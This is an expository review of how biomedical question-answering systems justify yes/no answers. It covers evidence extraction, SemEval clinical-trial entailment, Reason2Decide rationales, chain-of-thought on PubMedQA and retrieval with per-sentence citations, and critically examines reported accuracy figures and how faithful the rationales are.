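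Even the 86% accuracy is hard to interpret. It is far above the 78.0% human reference score on PubMedQA, yet the classifier has only about 6 million parameters, which is very small for a language model, so the test was probably easier than the standard PubMedQA one. The abstracts in the hydroxychloroquine example still include their conclusions, which PubMedQA removes. If the test texts also included theirs, the classifier often only had to recognise a stated answer. The scores also cover only single questions paired with a given text, without the search and the vote, so they don't measure how often the final verdict is right.

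### Showing the figures in place of "yes"

*BioNumQA-BERT* (Wu, Ting and colleagues, 2021), the other system that Kell and colleagues credited with rationales, does not give an exact answer. Its paper argues that a doctor who asks whether a vaccine works wants the effectiveness and the p-value, not just "yes", and that a system should supply that evidence and leave the judgement to the doctor.

They took 600 yes/no questions from BioASQ and PubMedQA and replaced each answer with the sentence or sentences in the abstract that contain the relevant numbers. For the statin question, that is the results sentence with the two atrial fibrillation percentages and the p-value. If either of two facts could answer a question, they accepted one or both. As in PubMedQA, they removed the abstracts' conclusions.

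Their model adapts BioBERT, a version of the language model BERT trained further on biomedical articles. BERT turns each token into a vector that reflects its context, and developers add a small layer on top for a particular task. Here the added layer picks a span of text, much as Science Checker's extractor does. It scores the span from token *i* to token *j* as *S*·*T*ᵢ + *E*·*T*ⱼ, where *T*ᵢ and *T*ⱼ are the vectors for those tokens, and *S* and *E* are vectors learned in training for span starts and ends. The highest-scoring span becomes the answer.

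BERT handles numbers badly because it learns a number's meaning from the surrounding words, as it does for any word. Since 0.01 and 0.02 appear in similar sentences, they get similar vectors. Wu and colleagues replaced every number with the same placeholder and added a separate code for its size. In the simpler of their two schemes, they wrote each number as a decimal fraction times a power of ten and put the fraction in a slot for that power. The 33 in the statin abstract is 0.33 × 10², so the slot for 10² holds 0.33. The p-value of 0.005 is 0.5 × 10⁻², so the slot for 10⁻² holds 0.5.

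The model's top answer matched the annotated one in 39.0% of cases, compared with 33.2% for BioBERT without the number codes. Further training on 4.3 million PubMed abstracts raised the model's match rate to 41.5%. A correct answer was among the top five in 79.3% of cases. When asked whether consulting a specialist in cancer in the elderly changes the treatment plan, the model picked the sentence reporting that 38.7% of plans changed, while BioBERT picked a loosely related one.

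The system's first choice is wrong in nearly three of five cases, which is not good enough for a clinic, although some answers may count as wrong only because they start or end in the wrong place. The design has an advantage over Science Checker's in that the system never outputs a verdict, so the extract cannot misrepresent one. But a doctor in a hurry has to interpret the figures without the confidence interval, which is in the next sentence of the abstract.

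### Marking the evidence in clinical trial reports

*SemEval-2023 Task 7* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023), part of an annual series of language processing competitions, scored the verdict and the evidence separately. It gave each system a statement and one section of a breast cancer trial report, such as the results or the list of side effects. Some statements compared two trials. The system had to label the statement as entailed or contradicted by the report, with no neutral option, and pick the lines that justified the label.

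Experts, including clinical trial organisers, wrote a true statement about a report and marked the lines that supported it. They then rewrote it as a false statement of about the same length and structure and marked the lines that contradicted it. This produced 2,400 statements. On average, about 8 of the 22 lines given to a system were evidence.

The team THiFLY had the best scores, with an F1 of 0.856 for labels and 0.853 for evidence. Always answering "entailment" gives 0.667 for labels, and most teams did not do significantly better. Jullien and colleagues call the measure macro-F1, but 0.667 is the F1 for the "entailment" class alone. Systems scored about 0.07 higher on average for evidence than for labels, so finding the right lines was easier than drawing the right conclusion from them.

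THiFLY's label score also depends partly on how the experts built the data. Every report had one true and one false statement, so the system compared the two and labelled the more convincing one "entailment". That comparison isn't possible for a doctor's question, which has no matching false statement.

The competition also offers some evidence on whether the order of the steps matters. Five teams extracted the evidence and then labelled the statement from it, while six labelled the statement first and looked for evidence afterwards. The two groups' label scores did not differ significantly, but the extract-first teams' evidence scores averaged 0.045 higher in F1 and 0.07 higher in precision. Jullien and colleagues suggest that the label-first systems suffered from confirmation bias, because they chose lines to fit a label they had already given.

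The individual scores give little support to that explanation, which would mean that extracting first yields better justifications as well as more trustworthy ones. The two best evidence scores in the competition, 0.853 and 0.842, both came from teams that labelled first. That group's average is lower mainly because of two weak entries, a system of hand-written rules (0.572) and a simple text-similarity model (0.671). With so few teams and such different models, the order of the steps may have had nothing to do with the difference.

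Vladika and Matthes (2023), in *Sebis at SemEval-2023 Task 7*, placed third on labels with the plain two-step design. One model judged each line of the report separately for relevance to the statement, and a second assigned the label from the selected lines. Like Sharma and colleagues, they addressed the shortage of training data by first training on existing entailment datasets, two general and one medical. They then compared seven language models on 200 development statements, using the lines that the experts had marked. DeBERTa-v3, a general model, scored 80.5 for labels, and the best biomedical model scored 67.0. All seven had the extra entailment training, so the gap must come from the models themselves. Skill at ordinary inference seems to have mattered more here than medical vocabulary.

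### Where the design breaks

If the extractor leaves out a caveat, neither the classifier nor a reader who sees only the extract can take it into account. Science Checker's extractors matched the annotated passage exactly in only about 40% of cases, but Rakotoson and colleagues found that they mostly captured the right passage with some extra words around it, which does less harm than leaving words out. Jullien and colleagues recommend selecting too much rather than too little, because a label often depends on a single line. But the closer the extract gets to the full abstract, the less reading it saves the doctor.

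Some answers cannot be found in any one passage. Jullien and colleagues give the example of a statement that patients with liver disease are eligible for a trial. It is true because none of the eligibility criteria excludes them, so the only adequate extract is the entire list. Vladika and Matthes found that their system selected every line for statements with phrases like "none of the patients", and they capped the selection at 20 lines. Evidence outside the text a system reads is an even bigger problem. Science Checker reads only abstracts, so its extractor misses any limitation that appears only in the body of the paper.

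An extractor that judges sentences one at a time can also miss that a later sentence qualifies an earlier one. Vladika and Matthes (2023), in their survey *Scientific Fact-Checking*, describe a common remedy, the joint model, which reads the claim and the whole abstract together and learns to select evidence and give the verdict at the same time. On SciFact, a test of 1,409 biomedical claims, the best joint model had an F1 of 0.672, against 0.634 for the best system with separate models. On the trial reports, Vladika and Matthes's own joint system scored 78.3 for labels and 80.4 for evidence, against 77.2 and 79.8 for their two-step version.

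These gains are small, and the joint system weakens the guarantee that motivated the design. Its model reads the whole report before selecting any lines, so the vector for each selected line carries information from the lines around it. The classifier receives these vectors instead of the lines alone, so its verdict can depend on text outside the evidence shown to the reader.

The classifier can also make mistakes when the extracted evidence is right. Vladika and Matthes list several such cases from their trial-report system. The system accepted a statement that neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells, affected most patients in a group, although the evidence line gave "4/69 (5.80%)". It also found a contradiction between a statement giving a minimum weight of 50 kg and a report requiring more than 110 lbs, which is practically the same.

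Showing the extract helps most with errors like these, because anyone who sees "4/69" next to "most patients" will notice the mistake. It helps less if the classifier ignored the extract and happened to be right. One SemEval team tested a system given only the statements, without the trial reports. It scored 0.584, below the 0.667 for always answering "entailment", so the wording of the statements revealed little about the answers. In datasets where "yes" is much more common than "no", a classifier can score higher without using the evidence.

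### What language models replaced

SemEval repeated the competition in 2024 but dropped the evidence part, so systems had to give only a label. *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) kept the original test statements and added altered versions to test how stable the answers were. For example, it changed "14 days" in a statement about how long a treatment lasts to "2 weeks", which should leave the label the same, and to "3 hours", which should change it.

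One measure, called faithfulness, is how often a system that had labelled the original statement correctly changed its label when the meaning changed. Despite its name, it concerns whether the label responds to the statement's meaning and does not involve a justification. A second measure, consistency, is how often the label stayed the same when the meaning did.

Most entries now used generative language models, which write text. On average these scored only 0.025 higher in F1 than classifiers like DeBERTa, but 0.15 higher on the faithfulness measure. Two generative systems tied for the best F1 at 0.80, below THiFLY's 0.856 from the year before. *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, which describes one entry, attributes the advantage of generative models to an ability to reason that BERT-type models lack. However, the system it describes scored 0.71 in F1, while three entries built on DeBERTa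 scored 0.77.

The strongest argument for language models was that they needed little preparation. According to *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024), GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, tied for first in the overall ranking although the team had not trained it on any trial reports. It came fifth in F1, with 0.78, but scored 0.95 on faithfulness. Developers no longer had to collect thousands of labelled examples and train an extractor and a classifier, with the risk that errors in one would ruin the results of the other.

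These models also accept far longer texts. Many of the older classifiers could not take a whole trial section as input, which was one practical reason to extract evidence first. But a language model that reads a whole report, gives a label and then quotes a line may have based the label on other lines. Developers could keep the guarantee by giving the language model only the extracts, but the omissions described above would remain.

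Opscidia later moved away from the yes/no verdict. Rakotoson, Massip and Laleye (2024) write in *Science Checker Reloaded* that earlier systems, including their own, had not been adopted in practice, partly because users could hardly interact with them. In the new version, the user searches for documents and picks one, often a full-length paper. The system then combines keyword search with search by meaning to find the relevant sections, and an extractor returns the passages that answer the question. The system has no classifier or vote, and the user can check the intermediate results. Two outputs to be written by a language model were still under construction.

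Rakotoson and colleagues tested only the document search. On English questions about long Wikipedia articles, it scored 64.8 out of 100 on a ranking measure, compared with 57.0 for a standard keyword search. They had not yet measured how well the passages answer medical questions, and they planned to test whether users understand the responses.

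## Generating a written rationale with the answer

An extract can only repeat what an abstract contains, and about a fifth of the PubMedQA abstracts that Jin and colleagues examined give numbers with no phrase to interpret them. A written rationale can add the interpretation. For the statin question, it can include the facts that 16% is about half of 33% and that both figures come from one hospital. However, a model writing in its own words can make mistakes.

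A model can write this text after its answer or before it, and only text that comes before the answer can affect it.

### Explaining an answer already given

To train a model to answer before it explains, developers need examples that contain a question, the correct answer and a rationale. Given the statin abstract and the label "yes", the model learns to write that statins seem to reduce atrial fibrillation (AF). When a doctor later asks a new question, the model has to explain its own answer, which may be wrong. Its training examples never paired a wrong answer with an abstract that contradicts it. If the model has answered "no" to the statin question, it might write a rationale for "yes" anyway or make up grounds for "no".

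Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025), in *Reason2Decide*, call this mismatch exposure bias. They give an example from a telephone health service in Alberta, where a system reads a nurse's notes and recommends how soon the patient should get care. The notes describe an infant who repeatedly gasps for air, and the correct recommendation is to go to the emergency department at once. A model trained with an earlier method recommended seeing a doctor within 24 hours but gave a rationale for "immediate evaluation".

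The earlier method, Distilling Step-by-Step, trains a model to predict the label and write the rationale as two separate tasks, without tying the two outputs together. Reason2Decide makes the rationale depend on the label, and during training it gradually replaces the correct labels with the model's own predictions.

### How Reason2Decide trains a model

The method uses T5, a family of Google models that turn one text into another. One model handles every task, and a keyword at the start of the input selects the task. Below, *x* is the question with its abstract, *y* is the correct label and *r* is the reference rationale.

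In Stage 1, the model only learns to write rationales, with this loss:

> loss = −log *P*(*r* | "explain:" *x*)

*P* is the probability that the model assigns to the reference rationale given the input. The loss is zero when *P* is 1 and grows as *P* falls, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. The input contains no label, so the model has to infer the conclusion from the results.

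Stage 2 starts from the best Stage 1 model and trains it on both tasks together:

> prediction loss = −log *P*(*y* | "predict:" *x*)
>
> explanation loss = −log *P*(*r* | "given label:" *ỹ*, "explain:" *x*)

Here *ỹ* is the label that the model has to explain. With probability π it is the model's own current prediction, and otherwise it is the correct label. The value of π depends on how far the training has progressed. If the training lasts *T* steps, π is 0 for the first 0.05*T* steps. After that, at step *t*:

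> π = (*t* − 0.05*T*) / 0.6*T*, up to a maximum of 0.9

In a run of 10,000 steps, the model would explain only correct labels for the first 500 steps. The share of labels it predicted itself would then rise to 50% by step 3,500 and 90% by step 5,900. Hasan and colleagues capped this share at 90% to keep the model from reinforcing its own mistakes.

A weight α combines the two losses:

> total loss = α × prediction loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

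In Stage 2, the weight on prediction rises from 0 to 0.7 over the first 5% of steps and then stays there. Training therefore starts with explanation alone, as in Stage 1, and soon weights prediction more than twice as heavily as explanation.

The model runs twice for each new question. It first receives "predict:" with the question and abstract, and outputs the most probable label, such as "yes". It then receives "given label: yes, explain:" with the same text and generates the rationale.

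The explanation loss always compares the output with the reference rationale, which supports the correct label. This is a weakness when the model predicts the wrong label during training. If it predicts "no" for the statin question, its input contains "given label: no", but the target text still concludes that statins seem to reduce AF. The model therefore learns to ignore a wrong label, which probably leads to contradictions like the one in the infant example. These contradictions may help readers, who can notice that the answer and the reason disagree, but they work against the match between label and rationale that Hasan and colleagues want.

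On the Alberta data, they used a language model to rate how well each rationale justified the predicted recommendation. Rationales from the largest T5 averaged 4.43 out of 5, compared with 4.19 for the better version of Distilling Step-by-Step. They did not use this rating for yes/no questions because they considered the labels too simple.

### Reason2Decide on PubMedQA and BioASQ

Hasan and colleagues trained T5 models with 77, 250 and 800 million parameters and averaged the results over three runs. They compared Reason2Decide with the same models trained on labels alone or with Distilling Step-by-Step. They also tested three much larger language models without training them on the task: Aloe, a medical model with 8 billion parameters, and two sizes of Qwen-3, a general model from Alibaba.

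| Model and training | PubMedQA accuracy | PubMedQA macro-F1 | BioASQ accuracy | BioASQ macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small, labels only | 91.9 | 52.2 | 72.8 | 64.8 |
| T5-Small, Distilling Step-by-Step | 93.1 | 53.6 | 71.1 | 66.0 |
| T5-Small, Reason2Decide | 93.5 | 55.0 | 73.6 | 67.6 |
| T5-Base, labels only | 94.6 | 57.3 | 67.9 | 53.7 |
| T5-Base, Distilling Step-by-Step | 95.0 | 58.2 | 71.5 | 66.3 |
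| T5-Base, Reason2Decide | 95.0 | 58.1 | 74.0 | 68.0 |
| T5-Large, labels only | 95.7 | 59.6 | 74.0 | 66.8 |
| T5-Large, Distilling Step-by-Step | 95.9 | 59.9 | 70.7 | 65.7 |
| T5-Large, Reason2Decide | 96.1 | 60.3 | 73.2 | 66.6 |
| Aloe, 8 billion parameters | 95.3 | 45.3 | 81.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen-3, 8 billion parameters | 87.9 | 52.9 | 75.6 | 50.3 |
| Qwen-3, 32 billion parameters | 90.8 | 58.3 | 76.8 | 50.7 |

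The 96% accuracy that Hasan and colleagues report on PubMedQA is not directly comparable to the human reference score of 78%, because the test sets differ. They trained on 70,000 of PubMedQA's artificial questions and tested on 10,000 more, plus the 1,000 that people had labelled by hand. If the 10,000 kept the artificial set's 92.8% share of "yes" answers, a system that always answers "yes" would be right about 89% of the time on the whole test set.

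The macro-F1 is low for a related reason. No artificial question has the answer "maybe", so the model never learns to output it, and its F1 for the 110 "maybe" questions in the test set is zero. Since macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the three answers, it can't exceed 66.7. T5-Large's macro-F1 of 60.3 means that its F1 scores for "yes" and "no" average about 90.

The combined accuracy also doesn't show how well the model did on real research questions. An accuracy of 96.05% on 11,000 questions means about 435 errors. The 110 "maybe" questions account for 110 of them, but the other 325 could be on any of the remaining questions. Accuracy on the hand-labelled questions could therefore be anywhere from 56.5%, which is barely better than always answering "yes", to 89%.

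On PubMedQA, Reason2Decide's advantage over training on labels alone shrinks as the models grow, from 2.8 points of macro-F1 for the smallest to 0.7 for the largest. The BioASQ test set has only 82 questions, so each question accounts for 1.2 points of accuracy. A 95% confidence interval around 74% runs from about 64% to 83%, which includes the accuracy of every model in the table. With T5-Large, training on labels alone did slightly better than Reason2Decide.

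Hasan and colleagues write that Reason2Decide beat both Qwen models on all datasets, which is true of macro-F1, but both Qwen models had higher accuracy on BioASQ than any T5 model. The Qwen models' macro-F1 on BioASQ is also odd, at almost exactly two thirds of their accuracy. This could happen if they sometimes replied with something other than "yes" or "no" and the scoring counted such replies as a third class with an F1 of zero. If so, their macro-F1 for "yes" and "no" alone would be about 75, well above the best T5 result of 68.

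Hasan and colleagues also tested T5-Base with one component of the method removed at a time. On BioASQ, macro-F1 fell by about two points without Stage 1 and by almost seven without the gradual warm-up. Using only correct labels in Stage 2 left macro-F1 almost unchanged (68.06, compared with 68.02 for the full method), although the rationales resembled the references a little less. Replacing the labels added 2.6 points on the Alberta recommendations, which have 12 possible labels, but this remedy for exposure bias had no measurable effect on the answers to yes/no questions. There was little exposure bias to remedy on PubMedQA, where the model was right 95% of the time and so rarely had to explain a wrong answer.

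The reference rationales are weak as explanations. For PubMedQA, they are the abstracts' conclusions, which can restate the verdict without the figures behind it, as in the statin example. For BioASQ, Hasan and colleagues had Qwen-3 summarise the snippets and trained on the summaries, although experts had written an ideal answer for each question. They plan to have people evaluate the rationales.

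A Reason2Decide rationale cannot influence the answer it explains, because the model predicts the label in a separate run before it writes the rationale. Learning to write rationales in Stage 1 may improve the model's answers in general, but the rationale for any one question only shows what the model writes when its input contains the predicted label.

### Weighing textbook passages

Abstracts and questions often leave out background knowledge that an explanation needs, such as how a drug works. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Explanations in Medical Question-Answering by Expectation Maximization Inference over Evidence*, take it from a medical textbook. Their questions come mostly from medical exams and have four options, so the method is not built for yes/no questions. It is another answer-first design, and it works as follows:

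1. A separate model, BioLinkBERT, reads the question and picks one of the four options.
2. A search engine uses that answer as its query and looks for relevant documents in StatPearls, a medical reference work with about 9,000 documents in their copy. The system splits the documents into paragraphs and keeps the ten that share the most words with the answer.
3. One part of the writing model reads the question and answer, and another reads each paragraph separately. Reading all ten as one long text would exceed the model's length limit.
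4. The model writes the explanation and draws on each paragraph in proportion to a weight. The ten weights add up to 1.

Nobody had labelled which paragraphs matter, so Sun and colleagues infer the weights with expectation maximization, a standard method for estimating quantities that no one can observe directly. It alternates between two steps. In the expectation step, the model produces an explanation from each paragraph alone and compares it with the reference explanation. The measure is cross-entropy, which is lower when the two are closer. If *H*ⱼ is the cross-entropy for paragraph *j*, the paragraph's weight is

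> *z*ⱼ = exp(1/(λ*H*ⱼ)) / Σᵢ exp(1/(λ*H*ᵢ))

where the sum runs over all ten paragraphs. In the maximization step, the weights stay fixed, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the reference explanation more probable. The two steps repeat until the weights barely change.

The number λ starts near 1 and shrinks by about 1% per round, which concentrates the weights on the best paragraphs. Suppose there are only two paragraphs, with cross-entropies of 2 and 4. When λ is 1, their weights are 56% and 44%. After 200 rounds, λ is about 0.135 and the weights are 86% and 14%.

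A new question has no reference explanation, so the system compares the explanation it generates from each paragraph with the one it generated from all ten paragraphs in the previous round. Paragraphs whose explanations match that earlier one more closely get more weight, so a mistake in it can raise the weight of paragraphs that fit the mistake.

Weighting the textbook paragraphs made the explanations more like the reference explanations. On ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, the method scored 32.2 on questions about patients, compared with 22.6 when all paragraphs had equal weight and 18.6 for a similar model with no textbook. On questions of general medical knowledge, the scores were 28.0, 21.2 and 15.6. Word overlap is weak evidence of quality, since a fluent explanation can still be wrong (Wang, Mercer and colleagues, 2025, *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering*).

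In an example from Sun and colleagues, a model wrote false explanations for both the correct answer and a wrong one. A woman with type 2 diabetes starts a drug that makes her liver release less glucose and her tissues take up more, and the question is which drug it was. The correct answer is metformin. Given that answer, the explanation model described metformin as a hormone that increases insulin output, but metformin is not a hormone and does not work that way. BioLinkBERT had picked acarbose, a drug that slows the digestion of starch in the gut. Given acarbose, the explanation model wrote that the drug binds to receptors in the liver and lowers its glucose output, which is false but would justify the wrong answer. Sun and colleagues write that this second explanation still points to metformin, but the explanation they print never mentions metformin.

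This case is typical of exposure bias. The model learned to explain correct answers, but BioLinkBERT is right on only 60% of the questions about patients and 56% of the others, so about four in ten explanations start from a wrong answer.

The weights could show a reader which textbook paragraphs the explanation relies on most. They don't help explain the answer, which BioLinkBERT picked before the search began. Adapting the method to yes/no questions would take some work, because a search for "yes" finds nothing useful. The system could first turn the question into a statement, as Sharma and colleagues did for BioASQ, and search for that.

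### Reasoning before answering

Chain-of-thought prompting reverses the order by asking a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, were among the first to try it on PubMedQA. They used two OpenAI models: InstructGPT, tuned to follow instructions, and Codex, trained on code as well as text.

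For a direct answer, the prompt gave the abstract and question and ended with words like "the answer is", which the model completed. For chain of thought, it ended with "Let's think step by step" or a variant such as "Let's think step by step like a medical expert". After the model wrote its reasoning, a second prompt asked for the answer.

Reasoning made the models much less accurate when the prompt contained no examples. InstructGPT got 73.2% of the 500 test questions right when it answered directly, but between 55.6% and 66.2% with five different reasoning prompts. The lowest of these scores is about what a system gets by always answering "yes". Codex fell from 73.2% to 53.4%. On US medical licensing questions, reasoning made almost no difference to InstructGPT, which scored 46.0% without it and 46.1% on average with it.

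Adding five solved questions to the prompt changed the result. Codex scored 73.0% when it answered directly and 76.4% when it reasoned first. The "reasoning" in those examples was the conclusion of each abstract, because PubMedQA has no other explanations. The examples therefore showed Codex how to write the missing conclusion and then base its answer on it. This probably explains part of the gain, since the human annotator who could see the conclusions also did much better than the one who could not. It also means that a typical reasoning trace might consist of "statin therapy seems to reduce AF", which gives a doctor little to check.

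Liévin and colleagues improved the score further by having Codex answer each question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and taking a vote. If *k* traces lead to *k* answers, the estimated probability of "yes" is the share of the traces that end in "yes":

> *P*("yes") ≈ (number of traces that end in "yes") / *k*

With 20 traces per question, accuracy was 78.2%, about the same as the human reference score, and 100 traces gave 78.0%. The share of traces that give each answer is also a rough indication of confidence, although it was less reliable on PubMedQA than on the exam questions. But voting makes the answer harder to justify. If 14 traces end in "yes" and 6 in "no", a system that shows the doctor one of the 14 hides the arguments for "no".

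### An expert reads fifty traces

Hother, a medical expert and co-author of the study, read 50 of InstructGPT's traces on the licensing questions. He noted whether each trace showed, at least once, sound reasoning, faulty reasoning, correct knowledge, missing knowledge, a correct reading of the question, or a misreading of it. InstructGPT had answered 16 of the 50 questions correctly.

| The trace contained at least one case of | 16 correct answers | 34 wrong answers |
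|---|---|---|
| a correct reasoning step | 15 | 20 |
| correct recall of knowledge | 14 | 22 |
| a correct reading of the question | 16 | 29 |
| an incorrect reasoning step | 2 | 29 |
| incorrect or insufficient knowledge | 4 | 25 |
| a misreading of the question | 1 | 17 |

Most rationales for wrong answers contained an error that an expert could find, which is what a doctor would hope for from a justification. But a quarter of the correct answers also rested on faulty or insufficient knowledge, and more than half of the wrong ones contained some sound reasoning. In 47% of the rationales for wrong answers, the model picked an option without having narrowed the choices down to one.

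The same model could also generate contradictory rationales for one question. The question described a nine-year-old boy with leukaemia and a particular chromosomal abnormality, and asked which factor most strongly suggested a poor outlook. With one prompt, the model generated a trace saying that children generally have a better outlook than adults, and selected the abnormality, which is correct. With another, it generated a trace saying that children under ten are much more likely to relapse, and selected the boy's age. Both traces read smoothly, and a reader who saw only the second would not know that the model had also produced the first.

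These findings come from one reader, an early model and exam questions, which demand more recall than PubMedQA does. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* is a newer comparison of twelve models on 500 questions for which experts had written out the reasoning. The accuracy of a model's answers did not predict the quality of its reasoning. MedGemma-27B, a fairly small medical model from Google, reasoned better than OpenAI's much larger o3.

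### When reasoning raises accuracy

In *Instruction Tuning and CoT Prompting for Contextual Medical QA with LLMs*, Le, Gong and colleagues (2025) repeated the PubMedQA comparison on four models with public weights. They tested each model as released and again after fine-tuning it briefly on PubMedQA questions.

| Model | As released: direct | As released: reasoning first | Fine-tuned: direct | Fine-tuned: reasoning first |
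|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 69.2 | 67.6 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 64.6 | 62.0 | 71.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 65.8 | 72.8 | 68.8 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 76.4 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 78.0 |

Before fine-tuning, reasoning lowered the accuracy of the two smaller models and raised that of the two larger ones. Two points on this test is only ten questions, so the 14-billion-parameter Qwen's 7-point gain is the only difference clearly larger than noise. After fine-tuning, reasoning changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points. A model that has learned from examples how PubMedQA labels its questions seems to gain nothing from writing out its steps.

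The two smaller models benefit from reasoning on other tasks. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested both on 25 tasks and found that reasoning before answering raised average accuracy from 46% to 69% for Llama 3.1 and from 52% to 77% for Qwen 2.5. Reasoning probably helps less on PubMedQA because many of its questions only require comparing two groups in a short text, which a model can often do without writing out its reasoning.

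Some of the accuracy lost to reasoning could also come from reading the abstract more carefully than the labels require. The correct answer to the statin question is "yes" because that was the study's conclusion. A trace that gives weight to the retrospective design and to a confidence interval that nearly reaches 1 could reasonably end in "maybe", which PubMedQA counts as an error.

Training a model to reason also helps less on PubMedQA than on exams. *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation* compares models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. MedReason, which learned to reason with the help of outside medical knowledge, outscored the ordinary Llama 3.1 by 62.9% to 51.5% on US licensing questions, but only by 69.6% to 65.9% on PubMedQA. A reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored slightly below Llama on both.

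Reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested the smallest MedGemma on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Its accuracy was 47.6% when it answered directly and 41.9% when it reasoned first. Reasoning corrected 512 wrong answers but made 750 correct ones wrong. In one case, the model correctly identified organophosphate poisoning and named the antidote, atropine, but continued reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse. A doctor could spot this contradiction by reading the trace, but not from the answer alone.

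Part of that loss may come from the test conditions. Sadanandan and Behzadan limited every reply to 256 tokens and counted a reply as wrong if their program could not find an answer in it, so a long reasoning trace could be cut off before it gave an answer. With worked examples in the prompt, the effect of reasoning reversed, as it had for Codex. MedGemma scored 40.8% with reasoning and 35.7% without, but both scores were lower than when it answered directly with no examples.

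The measured benefit of reasoning also depends on how the direct answer is obtained. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared two ways of getting direct answers from 36 models. They either asked for the answer alone, or began the answer for the model and cut it off after a few words. The second method prevents the model from reasoning before it answers, which it may do a little even when asked for the answer alone. For the most accurate model, reasoning added 2.7 points over the answers it gave on request and 16.0 points over the forced ones. In about one in five pairs of models, the choice of method changed which model gained more.

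Much of the apparent disagreement between studies could come from such details. Liévin and colleagues began the answer for the model, while Le and colleagues asked for a single letter. The question is also becoming harder to study, because the leading companies' flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off. When a doctor uses one of these models, it always reasons before answering, but it remains uncertain whether the reasoning trace reflects what produced the answer. Testing that takes separate experiments.

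### Reasoning only when a question needs it

In *To Reason or Not to*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a method they call selective chain of thought to try to reduce the time and computing power that reasoning takes. The prompt asks the model to decide first whether a question needs explicit reasoning. If it does, the model writes a reasoning trace and then answers. If the question only needs a known fact, such as whether a drug is approved for a disease, the model answers at once.

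They tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in the same sizes as the smaller models above, on PubMedQA and three sets of exam questions. On PubMedQA, the results were:

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | always reasons | 74.8 | 714 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | selective | 72.8 | 761 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | always reasons | 73.2 | 415 | 11.8 |
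| Qwen 2.5 | selective | 72.8 | 222 | 6.6 |

Qwen wrote about half as much text and got only two more of the 500 questions wrong. Llama's accuracy fell by two points and it wrote slightly more text than before, so the method saved some time but no tokens. Across the four datasets, the largest drop in accuracy was 2.9 points, and Qwen's accuracy rose by 5.7 points on a set of Spanish exam questions.

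Zhan and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a model that always answers directly, so it can't show whether reasoning helped on PubMedQA. Le and colleagues' results suggest that it may not have. The two studies also differ widely on what should be the same measurement. When it reasoned before answering, Llama 3.1 scored 62.0% in Le and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Zhan and colleagues', a gap larger than any effect of reasoning in Le and colleagues' table. Differences in prompt wording, length limit or model version could all contribute.

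A related experiment prompted Qwen to write traces of fixed lengths, from 100 to 600 words. Accuracy rose up to about 200 or 300 words and then fell. This length also suits justification, since a doctor who spends under three minutes on a search could read 200 words but would probably skim 600.

Selective reasoning is less convenient for a doctor who wants to know why the model gave an answer. Zhan and colleagues write that it preserves interpretability, but when the model answers a question immediately, it gives only a "yes" or "no". The doctor can therefore check the reasoning only for questions the model judged difficult, and the mistakes most likely to lack reasoning are those the model is confident about. A developer could ask for a rationale afterwards, but the model would then be explaining an answer it had already given, with the same risk of exposure bias as any other answer-first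 system.

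## Retrieving studies and citing them for each statement

Most of the models in the last section were given the right abstract. A doctor's question comes without one, so a system has to find studies before it can answer from them, as in retrieval-augmented generation. The usual justification is a short paragraph in which each sentence ends with the PMIDs (PubMed record numbers) of one or more papers. Producing these citations takes several steps, and an error in any of them is hard to see in the finished answer.

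### From the question to the cited answer

For the statin question, the system first needs a PubMed query. PubMed labels articles with Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a fixed vocabulary in which statins are "Hydroxymethylglutaryl-CoA Reductase Inhibitors". The query might combine that heading with "Atrial Fibrillation" and "Coronary Artery Bypass" using AND, to return only articles with all three. Each added heading narrows the results, so this query would miss a trial that indexers had filed under heart surgery in general.

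The search usually works in one of two ways. Keyword search mostly relies on BM25, a formula that scores an article higher the more of the query's words it contains, with extra weight for rare words. It misses articles that use a different word for the same thing. Dense retrieval turns the query and every article into vectors and returns the articles whose vectors are closest to the query's. It handles synonyms, but it is poor at telling two papers apart when they cover the same subject and report opposite findings.

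Both methods are fast but rough, so many systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question together with each of the top few hundred abstracts and reorders them by relevance. One popular reranker, MedCPT, was trained on 255 million clicks by PubMed users, but the papers people click on may not be the ones that settle a question.

The system then passes perhaps ten abstracts, or the best passages from them, to a language model and instructs it to answer only from these sources. If the selected text leaves out a caveat, the answer will too. The model may also answer from memory despite the instruction, or change "seems to reduce" to "reduces".

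The model can cite PMIDs as it writes the answer, or a separate step can look for a suitable paper for each finished sentence. The separate step leads to post-rationalisation, because it looks for evidence only after the sentence has been written.

In the BioASQ system of Yue and colleagues, a language model extracts keywords from the question and from a draft answer that it has written without any documents. The system adds synonyms and runs nine kinds of search, ranging from one that uses only the most important keyword to one that uses the full question. Two rerankers sort the pooled results, with the slower one handling only the top of the list. A language model then scores each paper 2 if it answers the question, 1 if it gives partial or background information, and 0 if it is unrelated. For yes/no questions, the system keeps only papers that score 2, unless there are fewer than ten.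 The draft answer helps to find papers whose terms don't appear in the question, but it probably also biases the search towards the model's initial answer.

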